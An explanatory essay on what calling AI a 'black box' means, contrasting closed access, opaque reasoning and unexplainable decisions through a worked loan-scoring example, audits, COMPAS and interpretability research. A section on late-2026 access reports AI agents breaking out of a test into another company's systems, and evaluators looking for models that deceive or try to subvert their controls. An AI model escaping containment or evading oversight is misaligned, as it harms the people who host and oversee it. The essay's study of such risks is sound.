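# Three meanings of "black box" in AI: closed access, opaque reasoning and unexplainable decisions

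## What it means to call an AI system a black box

A black box is a system that people know by its inputs and outputs, not its workings. The phrase comes from 1940s electrical engineering, and people now routinely apply it to artificial intelligence. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beisbart notes that many AI systems have this reputation and that even computer scientists struggle to understand why an application produces a certain output for a given input.

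People call an AI system a black box for three different reasons. The owner may refuse to let outsiders examine it. The system may be fully open to inspection, yet nobody can follow how it gets from input to output. Or nobody may be able to give an adequate reason for a particular decision to the person it affects. The difference matters in practice because publishing a system would resolve a complaint about secrecy but might not resolve a complaint that experts cannot follow the system even with full access.

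### From sealed equipment to AI

In engineering, "black box" describes a situation more than a type of machine. An engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals. She may apply any voltage she likes to the input and read the output, and from that record she has to work out what she can about the contents. Sometimes the box really was sealed, as when a secret bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth sending back for repair. At other times the box was merely inconvenient to open. A telephone engineer looking for a fault, for example, would not take apart a mass of working machinery without good cause.

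An engineer who has only a record of a device's inputs and outputs can learn no more than that record contains, however she analyses it. She cannot determine what is inside the device, because indefinitely many different circuits produce the same behaviour. Calling something a black box was not originally a criticism. Software testers still treat programs as black boxes on purpose, checking that given inputs produce the expected outputs even when the source code is available.

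Accounts of the name's origin differ. Harvard Design Magazine's *black box* traces it to the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command during the Second World War, where black boxes were primitive computers that guided night raids. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994), by the historian Peter Galison, traces it to MIT's wartime radar laboratory, which housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. Galison also describes how a wartime device for predicting the path of enemy aircraft became, for the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a model for understanding the universe. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to *Building the Black Box*, by the historian Elizabeth Petrick, cyberneticians took the concept from electronic engineers in the 1950s and 1960s and applied it in many sciences, including to models of the human brain.

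Wiener gave his fullest definition of a black box in the preface to the second edition (1961) of *Cybernetics* (1948). He defined it as a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, but about whose structure we do not necessarily have any information. Its opposite is a white box, which somebody has built to a known plan to secure a known relation between input and output. Wiener also described how to imitate a black box with white boxes. An engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and a set of white boxes, compares the outputs, and adjusts the contribution of each white box until the assembly does what the black box does. The engineer can thus reproduce the black box's behavior without learning how it works, and the internal structure of the copy "may be vastly different". Wiener warned that both terms were of "not very well determined usage",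 and their usage is still unsettled.

By the mid-1990s, neural networks, the family of programs behind most of today's AI, were drawing a related complaint. The computer scientist Sebastian Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, wrote that critics often faulted them for being hard for humans to comprehend, and he proposed a method for extracting if-then rules from them. The networks of that time were small. Scientific American reported that deciphering the black box had become "exponentially harder and more urgent" in the twenty-five years since the roboticist Dean Pomerleau used one to steer a van. The phrase had also changed meaning, because a researcher could print out every number in these networks and still find them hard to understand.

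The law professor Frank Pasquale returned attention to secrecy with his 2015 book *The Black Box Society*. He used "black box" to mean both a recording device, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and a system whose workings are secret or unknown. Pasquale thought that people now live with both, because firms and governments record their activity but people cannot find out where the data go or what decisions follow. In an interview with Lawrence Joseph, *Interview on the Black Box Society* (2014), he said this was because trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements hide the programming.

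Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, credit Pasquale with popularizing the concept, but they distrust the metaphor because it encourages people to think that whatever matters politically about an algorithm must be hidden inside it. They point to gig workers who have learned to game a ride-hailing company's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm. These workers are investigating a black box in the old engineering sense.

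### A small model and a large one

Take an invented lender that scores every applicant for a loan by one rule:

Score = 50 + 2 × (years in job) − 10 × (late payments) − 0.5 × (debt ratio in per cent)

The lender approves a loan at a score of 30 or more. An applicant has spent 3 years in her job, has made 2 late payments and has a debt ratio of 40%. She starts with 50 points, gains 6 for her years in the job, and loses 20 for the late payments and 20 for her debt ratio. Her score is 16, so the lender refuses her.

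In AI terms, this rule is a model, a procedure that turns inputs (here, three facts about a person) into an output. Its weights are the numbers inside it that determine the output for any input: 50, 2, −10 and −0.5. Even with a model this small, behaviour does not reveal workings. Suppose the lender doubled every weight and also doubled the pass mark, to 60. The applicant would score 32, and the lender would still refuse her. Every other applicant would also get the same answer as before, so a person who saw only approvals and refusals could never tell the two rules apart.

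A lender could choose the weights by hand or obtain them by training. In training, a computer starts with arbitrary weights, applies the model to past borrowers whose repayment record the lender knows, and measures how far the predictions miss. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Wiener described a similar early procedure, used by a checkers-playing machine built at IBM. The machine gave tentative weightings to factors such as the number of pieces on each side and their mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. At intervals it recalculated the weightings from the games it had won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it.

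The programmer had chosen what the machine would count, but not how much weight to give each thing. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the philosopher Carlos Zednik describes the same division of labour in modern machine learning, the branch of AI that relies on training. Developers choose the general form of the model, the training procedure and the data. They don't usually choose the values of the weights, so they don't wholly determine how the model solves its problem. Zednik sees this as a drawback but also as an advantage, because training can find subtle solutions that no programmer would have thought of.

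A neural network is a model made of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the results, much as the loan rule does. It then applies another simple step to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero, and passes the outcome to units in the next layer. This extra step can make the effect of one input depend on another. In the loan rule, a late payment takes away 10 points for every applicant. But suppose a unit computes 10 × late payments + 0.5 × debt ratio − 30 and replaces negative results with zero. For someone with a debt ratio of 40%, a second late payment raises the unit's output from 0 to 10. For someone with a ratio of 20%, it changes nothing. In a large network, such dependencies accumulate over many layers. Zednik gives this as a reason why people who know the individual weights may still be almost unable to understand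 how a given input leads to a given output.

A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which have billions of weights. The lender could give such a model the whole application in ordinary prose instead of three figures.

A question about any model, small or large, can concern the whole model or one decision it produces. The whole model covers every applicant who might come along. A regulator who suspects discrimination wants to know about the whole model, since she can learn little from one refusal about how the lender treats everyone else. The refused applicant wants to know about the single run of the procedure that took 3, 2 and 40 and gave 16.

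### Three complaints from one applicant

Suppose first that the lender uses the short rule but does not show it to the applicant. This is closed access, in which the internals could be shown but the person asking may not see them. The obstacle here is the lender's policy. If the lender printed the rule in its refusal letter, the applicant could check the arithmetic by hand.

Now suppose that the lender has replaced the rule with a large neural network and, unusually, gives her the whole network. Her complaint is now about opaque reasoning. She and her advisers can see all of the network's billions of weights and run it on any application they choose, but they cannot follow how it produces its output.

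Her remaining complaint concerns her own case: "Nobody can tell me why I was refused." Her refusal is an unexplainable decision, meaning that no true and adequate reason for the output is available to the person who needs one. A letter telling her that her score was too low would be true but inadequate, because she would know no more than before. A letter citing her postcode would give her something to dispute, but it would be false, because the lender's rule does not use postcodes. Writers disagree about how much a reason must contain to be adequate.

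Each complaint also depends on who is making it. Zednik, building on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, holds that a computing system is opaque only to particular people, not in itself. His example is a system for assessing loan risk. A bank teller enters the applicant's details and needs to know only what kind of entry each field takes and which output to pass on. A back-office employee uses that output to help decide on the loan. Software engineers have to find and change the quantities that link the input to the output, while a regulator's examiner checks whether the system complies with privacy and discrimination law. The applicant is affected by the decision.

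Each of the three complaints applies to different people. The applicant cannot see the lender's rule, but the engineer who maintains it can, and an examiner may have a legal right to see it. A statistician may easily follow a formula of thirty terms that would baffle most borrowers. An explanation in terms of weights might satisfy the engineer but be useless to the applicant, who wants to know what in her circumstances counted against her. A system may also be unclear to everyone. Zednik remarks that developers, who normally have access to all the weights, are often the first to ask for further explanation.

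### Four views of the real problem

Writers disagree about which of these complaints deserves the most attention. Some think the main problem is closed access, because companies and public bodies withhold systems that they could open to the people affected. Others think it is opaque reasoning, which remains even when every weight is public. A third group puts unexplainable decisions first, arguing that a person needs a reason for what happened to her, whether or not anyone understands the model as a whole. Still others think that reliability matters more than understanding, and that people should judge a system by how well it performs under proper testing.

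## The view that the problem is closed access

On this view, someone chose to close most harmful black boxes and could still open them. Pasquale made this case in *The Black Box Society* about reputation and credit scoring, internet search, and finance. He compared the result to a one-way mirror, through which companies watch people who cannot look back. He acknowledged that the programs were complicated. In finance, he identified three barriers to scrutiny: technical complexity, secrecy, and economic-espionage laws that can put a whistle-blower in prison. Legislators could address the secrecy and the espionage laws.

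One of his cases shows how little information may be missing. In late September 2011, many Twitter users were posting hashtags for the Occupy Wall Street protests, but the protests did not appear in the site's trending topics. Activists accused the company of censorship. Twitter answered that the list tracked how fast a term's use was rising, not how popular the term was. The company could easily have explained this beforehand, but outsiders would still have had to trust the explanation.

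In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), the Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone sorts opacity into three kinds, much as the sociologist Jenna Burrell did in 2016. He grants that engineers often cannot say exactly why a deep network gave a certain output, and that many people lack the training to understand a system that a statistician could follow. But he thinks the third kind, deliberate secrecy, is the most consequential, and that institutions use complexity as an excuse for it. However complex a model is, its owner can still report how often it makes mistakes and whom they affect.

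Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Journalists at STAT found that managers had told clinical staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. A Senate investigation found that the company's refusals of such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over policies, training materials and other internal documents. Cofone argues that the company had the revealing figures all along and could have released them without disclosing any code.

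Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate on appeal is not the error rate for all refusals. The doubling also doesn't separate the tool's effect from that of the 1% target. That target was a management policy that a person could not have found by reading every weight in nH Predict, so closed access covers such policies as well as the model.

### What an auditor can learn at each grade of access

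Suppose that the lender from the earlier example lets a consumer group submit invented applications but returns only "approved" or "refused". The group sets years in the job and late payments to zero and varies the debt ratio. It tries 50% (refused), 25% (approved), 37% (approved), 43% (refused), 40% (approved) and 41% (refused), so the cut-off is 40%. Halving the range in this way never takes more than seven queries for whole percentages from 0 to 100, because seven yes/no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities. Two more searches show that the cut-off rises to 44% for someone with one year in the job and falls to 20% for someone with one late payment. The group can now write down the lender's policy:

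Approve if debt ratio ≤ 40 + 4 × (years in job) − 20 × (late payments)

This formula gives every applicant the same decision as the lender's own rule, but it doesn't reveal the scale of the lender's points, because the doubled version described earlier would produce the same decisions. The group also cannot tell whether applicants start with 50 points and need 30, or start with 20 and need 0.

If the lender also returns the score, the group can recover the rule with four queries. An application with all zeros scores 50, which is the starting figure. One year in the job gives 52, so each year adds 2 points. One late payment gives 40, so each late payment subtracts 10. A debt ratio of 10% gives 45, so each percentage point subtracts half a point. The group can check the rule by predicting the refused applicant's score, 16, before submitting her details.

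Both methods depend on the group's guess that the rule is a weighted sum. If the lender took off 30 extra points at the sixth late payment, none of these queries would reveal it, but reading the printed rule would.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail how useful each grade of access is to an auditor. Black-box access lets the auditor send queries and see the outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access gives full access to the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code and documents. The table applies the paper's account to the lender and to a large model.

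| What the auditor receives | What she can establish about the lender | What she can do with a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers or other plain outputs | Who passes and who fails; the rule up to scale | Run test sets and search for inputs that cause failures |
| Numerical scores | The weights, if she has guessed the form of the rule | Use output probabilities to guide the search |
| Weights | The whole rule, including clauses her queries missed | Compute the most damaging inputs, study internal activity, train the model further |
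| Training data | Whether past borrowers resemble present applicants | Look for harmful, copyrighted or tampered material |
| Internal documents | Why the pass mark is 30 and what staff do with the score | Find shortcuts in development and flaws the developer already knew about |

According to Casper and colleagues, the main weakness of black-box testing is that testers can find a failure with a finite number of queries but cannot prove that there are none. They also point out that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small change to an input pushes the model furthest towards failure, whereas a black-box tester has to search for it. Researchers worked out some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, on open models first.

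They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. The auditor can find pandering in sample conversations, but would have stronger evidence of its absence if no classifier could detect from the model's internal activity whether a user had called herself liberal or conservative. Researchers are still developing methods for reading this activity, and whether seeing the internals brings understanding is a separate dispute.

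Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more value on black-box access. They consider it the minimum for an informative audit and list its advantages over deeper access. It carries less risk of leaks, works on any kind of model, and produces results that show how the system would behave in practice. They leave open when an auditor needs more access.

Two years later, Goyal, Cen and Ho measured this for three auditing tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). For each task, they trained a small neural network as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

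One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. This gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it with enough of them. Across 1,650 small classifiers, extra queries cut the auditor's average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditor was moderately large, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Another task was to catch a developer who answers a query about one person with the model's response to someone else. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditor ranked a random faked answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only yes/no predictions, the auditor's result stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. Access to the model's numerical scores raised the result by 0.08 on average, access to the last internal layer by another 0.06 and access to the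 first internal layer by 0.05.

In the remaining task, the auditor had to detect lies by four open-weight language models. On the same scale, it scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. But it generalized poorly. With full access and the most data, it averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds.

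The classifiers in the first two tasks were artificial, with only five inputs each, and a better-designed auditor might learn more from less information. Still, the results suggest that a regulator who suspects the lender of discrimination should ask for many decisions before she asks for weights. She needs the model's internals most when she cannot trust the lender to answer her queries honestly.

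### COMPAS: a secret score in court

The best-known dispute over a secret score concerns COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The scores are calculated from answers to a 137-item questionnaire, but the program's maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), treated the scoring method as a trade secret. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in calling COMPAS a black box because it is proprietary. The program's documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand.

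In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge referred to them in sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and could not test the accuracy of the scores when their developer, Northpointe, would not say how it calculated them.

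The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it required future reports to warn judges that Northpointe had invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Under the court's reasoning, the loan applicant could confirm her 3 years, 2 late payments and 40% debt ratio, but the lender could hide the 10-point penalty she might want to dispute.

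In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested the accuracy of COMPAS, whose method is secret. They compared predictions for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with records of who reoffended within two years, using data obtained by the news organisation ProPublica. COMPAS was right in 65.4% of cases. A simple model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right in 66.8%. People recruited online, who needed no expertise in criminal justice, did about as well when the researchers pooled their answers.

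On this evidence, keeping COMPAS secret protected no advantage in accuracy, and a court could have had predictions at least as good from a formula short enough to print in the pre-sentence report. But the data come from one county and record arrests, which miss crimes the police never detect. Similar accuracy also doesn't show how COMPAS works, since very different calculations can be about equally accurate.

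### The defences of secrecy

Trade secrecy is the usual defence of closed access. Cofone accepts it for many consumer products, but not as a reason to withhold error rates or validation studies when a system decides on credit, jobs or insurance. It is also a weak defence for very simple rules, since a competitor who received scores could copy the loan rule with four queries. It is stronger for large models. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary query access to reconstruct features of a model, extract training data and train imitations.

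Owners also say that people will game a rule once they know it. Cofone replies that people can game a rule only if they can change what it measures with little effort or expense, and without deserving a better result. Someone who starts paying on time because the lender penalises late payments has become a better borrower, so the lender has no case on this ground for hiding the penalty. It does have a case for hiding how it measures the debt ratio, because an applicant could move her debts into her husband's name for the week of the application without becoming a better borrower.

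The security argument is strongest against publishing the weights of powerful models. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models. Anyone with the weights can attempt this, and a company cannot recall the weights once people have copied them.

Most people who object to closed access want less than publication, though. Cofone proposes giving the public aggregate results, regulators detailed validation studies, and independent auditors access to the code under non-disclosure agreements. The Minnesota court similarly ordered UnitedHealth to give particular documents to particular parties. In a 2025 credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court or regulator should examine disputed secrets confidentially.

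Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could test an AI model on the company's servers without being able to copy its weights, or work on the company's premises as nuclear inspectors do. They add that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because rival developers regularly try to recruit them. They admit that nobody has worked out how to make remote access broad enough for a serious audit without letting the auditor reconstruct the model.

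A drawback of confidential review is that the public has to trust a reviewer who may be unable to show the evidence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes an existing contract that bars evaluators from publishing an AI company's confidential information without the company's consent. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can be information the companies regard as intellectual property.

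### Access to leading models in late 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that outside access to the most advanced models was often limited to queries and depended on the developer's discretion. Developers' average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what they disclose publicly, was 40 out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 the year before. In the index's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, published by Stanford CRFM, OpenAI scored zero for explaining how it acquired its training data, although it had named broad sources such as public information and its own users.

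Regulators have some legal power to get information from developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documentation and other information from the providers of general-purpose models. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself and ask for access to source code. Its enforcement powers over these providers took effect in August 2026. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the state's definition of these incidents is too narrow to cover the most serious incident of the summer.

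That incident happened in July, when OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the investigators had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

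In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI made a more ambitious promise to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, explained why this mattered in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested the finished model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, which no test of the model can reveal. At the end of the month, the heads of six companies signed a White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as a voluntary pledge that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

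Negotiations over the details were difficult. In early October, sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said familiar evaluators controlled their own conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

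On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR, a nonprofit that had supplied two of the three investigators of the July incident, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data.

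These agreements go well beyond query access but fall short of the September promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes six weeks of access to "a handful" of models and calls this "not comparable" to an employee's access. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that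 none will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's, but in September it was still working out what the evaluators could see and how they would report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

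Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and plans to start in early December. OpenAI will decide whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

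## The view that the problem is reasoning no one can follow

On this view, a lender could disclose everything about its large neural network, including the code, training data and internal documents, and even its own engineers still could not follow the reasoning behind refusing a loan. *Seeing without knowing*, an article in the journal New Media & Society, criticises the common assumption that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it.

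Scientists face this difficulty even with models they built themselves. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes how a network might sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer by relying on non-medical information accidentally left in the images. Its accuracy looks high, and the scientists can inspect every weight, but they still struggle to anticipate the error because what the network relies on often matches no concept they use.

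### Humphreys's two definitions

Most writers start from a definition developed in the study of computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process and on the person. For example, one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

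This definition also covers secrecy, since the lender's short, hidden rule is opaque to the applicant until she reads it. The view in this section needs Humphreys's stronger notion of *essential* opacity. A process is essentially opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque, because they run too many steps too fast for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

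"Impossible" here means impossible in practice, not logically impossible. Humphreys calls it "a philosophical fantasy" to say that people could in principle work out any simulation without a computer. Zednik takes the limits to be a person's time, money and computing power, so better tools could make some systems less opaque. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, similarly treats essential opacity as a relation between particular knowers and a particular process, which lasts as long as the knowers have no realistic way to overcome their limits.

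Opacity also depends on the available mathematics. Humphreys accepts that it would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now have to simulate, even though human nature would not have changed. Calling a neural network essentially opaque is therefore a claim about people with their present methods, and a discovery could overturn it.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles what the relevant elements are. If they are large, such as "the program solved these equations for this date", there are few enough for a scientist to know them all. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that anybody needs to. Beisbart prefers to define opacity by degree, so that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

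### What exactly nobody knows

In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel divided the problem into three things a person may not know about a computer system: how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements that algorithm, and how the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

An applicant may know the lender's whole formula, and so know the algorithm, without knowing whether the program applied it correctly. The code may count a late payment twice when the borrower has two accounts, which the formula would not show. Even if the code is right, the program may have misread her debt ratio of 4% as 40% on the day she applied, and she would need the record of that run to find out. Because the rule is so short, an engineer could check the algorithm, the code and the run in an afternoon. With a large network, the engineer could still test the code and keep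 the record of the run, but would not know how the algorithm works as a whole.

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, splits this last kind of ignorance in two. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights came from its training data. He compares two reasons a doctor might give for diagnosing cancer. She might point to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or say that the patient's symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer.

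Opaque reasoning and opaque training can occur separately. Suppose the lender had trained its short rule on past borrowers. The applicant could still check by hand that two late payments lowered her score by 20 points, but perhaps nobody could tell her why training had produced a penalty of 10 points each rather than 9. Søgaard also points out that a computer choosing weights at random could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, produce an exact copy of a trained network. The copy would be just as hard to follow as the original, even though it had never been trained.

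According to Søgaard, training-opacity arises because training adjusts the weights a little at a time on small batches of data, the order of the data affects the result, and developers often do not record that order. By this standard, even a network with two weights is training-opaque. If the lender had instead set the penalty by counting how many past borrowers with late payments had defaulted, anyone with the files could recompute it.

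### Why a complete record of training may not be enough

Søgaard's account suggests a remedy: keeping the training history. Stein and Raidl (June 2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, doubt that this would be enough. They use "learning opacity" for people's failure to understand how the weights change during training and why training succeeds, stalls or ends where it does. A researcher can have a complete description of the process, including the algorithm, data, settings and source code, and still not understand these things. Stein and Raidl attribute this difficulty to three features that training shares with weather systems and animal populations: sensitivity to initial conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to context.

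A toy network shows how feedback and starting values affect training. It multiplies its input by one weight, then by another. A developer trains it on a single example, with an input of 1 and a right answer of 1. The weights start at 1 and 0.2, so the output is 0.2 and the error is 0.8. Under the usual training method, with a typical choice of step size, each weight changes by 0.2 × the error × *the other weight*, so the value of each weight affects how much the other changes. The first weight rises by 0.032 and the second by 0.16. On the next round the error is smaller, but the first weight rises by more, 0.045, because the second weight has grown.

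After about a dozen rounds, the weights settle at about 1.25 and 0.80, which multiply to 1. If the developer starts with 0.2 and 1 instead, the weights settle at about 0.80 and 1.25. The two networks give the same answer to every input, and nothing in the training example explains why the first weight is 1.25 in one and 0.80 in the other. In a real network, the adjustment to each weight can depend on all the others, and researchers have found no usable formula for predicting where the weights will settle.

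Real networks can be much more sensitive to their starting weights. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which one parameter of the distribution from which researchers drew those weights determined whether the same network learned its task. Developers have few principles for choosing such settings and often guess, then adjust.

Stein and Raidl use "context" to mean the training data and the order in which the network receives it. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on simple shapes, such as squares and circles, before more varied ones. The timing of the switch affected how well the network later classified new shapes. In another, a change to one training image that was too small for a person to see reversed the trained model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images, which nobody could have foreseen by looking at the data.

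Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity is due neither to lack of access nor to people's cognitive limits. They also conclude that some of it may be irreducible, because removing the features that cause it would change how networks learn. They argue the point about access well, but the point about cognitive limits is less convincing. Much of their evidence is that experts cannot predict what training will do before they run it, and a mind that could run the training in its head could predict this.

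In their example of predators and prey, ecologists have no formula for each hunt and birth, but they can describe how the two populations rise and fall. Stein and Raidl suggest that researchers might find a similarly coarse description of training, which might explain why training succeeds or fails, though it would not explain every weight.

### Why visible weights do not read as reasons

Someone who cares only about one refusal might ignore where the weights came from and read the weights themselves, which is possible with the short rule. The −10 can be read as a reason because somebody decided that it would multiply late payments, and everyone involved knows what a late payment is.

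People decide what a neural network's inputs and outputs mean, such as the debt ratio and the score in the lender's model, but nobody assigns a meaning to the units in between. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error, whether or not the results match a concept that anybody has. The earlier unit that combined late payments with the debt ratio may therefore not measure financial strain, even if a reader would call it that. A unit's position doesn't show what it means either. Søgaard notes that the number of equivalent ways to rearrange a layer grows quickly with its size, passing 3.5 million at ten units.

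A climate model is easier to explain than a neural network. Beisbart discusses a British climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. This figure can be explained by the initial state of the model's oceans and atmosphere and the laws that govern them, which people can know because they built the model out of those quantities. No human being could follow an explanation based on the physics of the computer's circuits or its billions of calculations. A neural network's circuits and calculations are available in full, but nobody has supplied comparable quantities that would explain its results.

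Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar gap. Weinberg said that a powerful enough computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, but its owner would have only "a mountain of computer tape". He asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists would at least already have the concept of temperature, while someone reading a network's weights may first have to work out which concepts to look for.

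Søgaard argues that missing labels do not make a network opaque. Scientists often combine several quantities into one, such as volume and density into mass, and nobody finds the result mysterious. A small model with a few unlabelled intermediate quantities can still be easy to follow. He is right about small models. If the lender's network had only the strain unit, an engineer could work out what it did in a minute and name it. This is much harder when a unit combines hundreds of others, each of which is itself an unnamed combination.

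The reasoning is even harder to follow when concepts and units do not match one to one. According to Ratti, Humphreys in his later work called the representations in neural networks "implicit" and "distributed". A person has to make further inferences to find out what an implicit representation refers to. In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern across many units. A single unit can also respond to several unrelated concepts.

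The leading explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). According to this hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern of activity and letting the patterns overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts occur together.

Imagine that the lender's network reads applications in prose and has to keep track of three events in an applicant's life with only two units. Each event sets the units to a different pair of values:

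| Event in the application | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1 | 0 |
| Illness | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Divorce | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for an event, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by that unit's number in the event's row, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If the application mentions only illness, the check for illness gives 1. The checks for redundancy and divorce each give −0.5, which becomes zero, so two units are enough to distinguish the three events.

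If an applicant mentions both redundancy and illness, the units' values add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks for redundancy and illness each give only 0.5. If she mentions all three events, the values cancel to zero and the network detects none of them. Such applicants may be so rare that the mistake persists through training.

Suppose an engineer who knows none of this examines the first unit. She sees that it responds to all three events, and that a value of −0.5 could mean illness or divorce, so she might record that the unit has no clear meaning. She could find the three events only by examining both units together and knowing which combinations to look for. A network with thousands of units in each layer has far more combinations to try. How far researchers can undo this packing in real models is a separate dispute.

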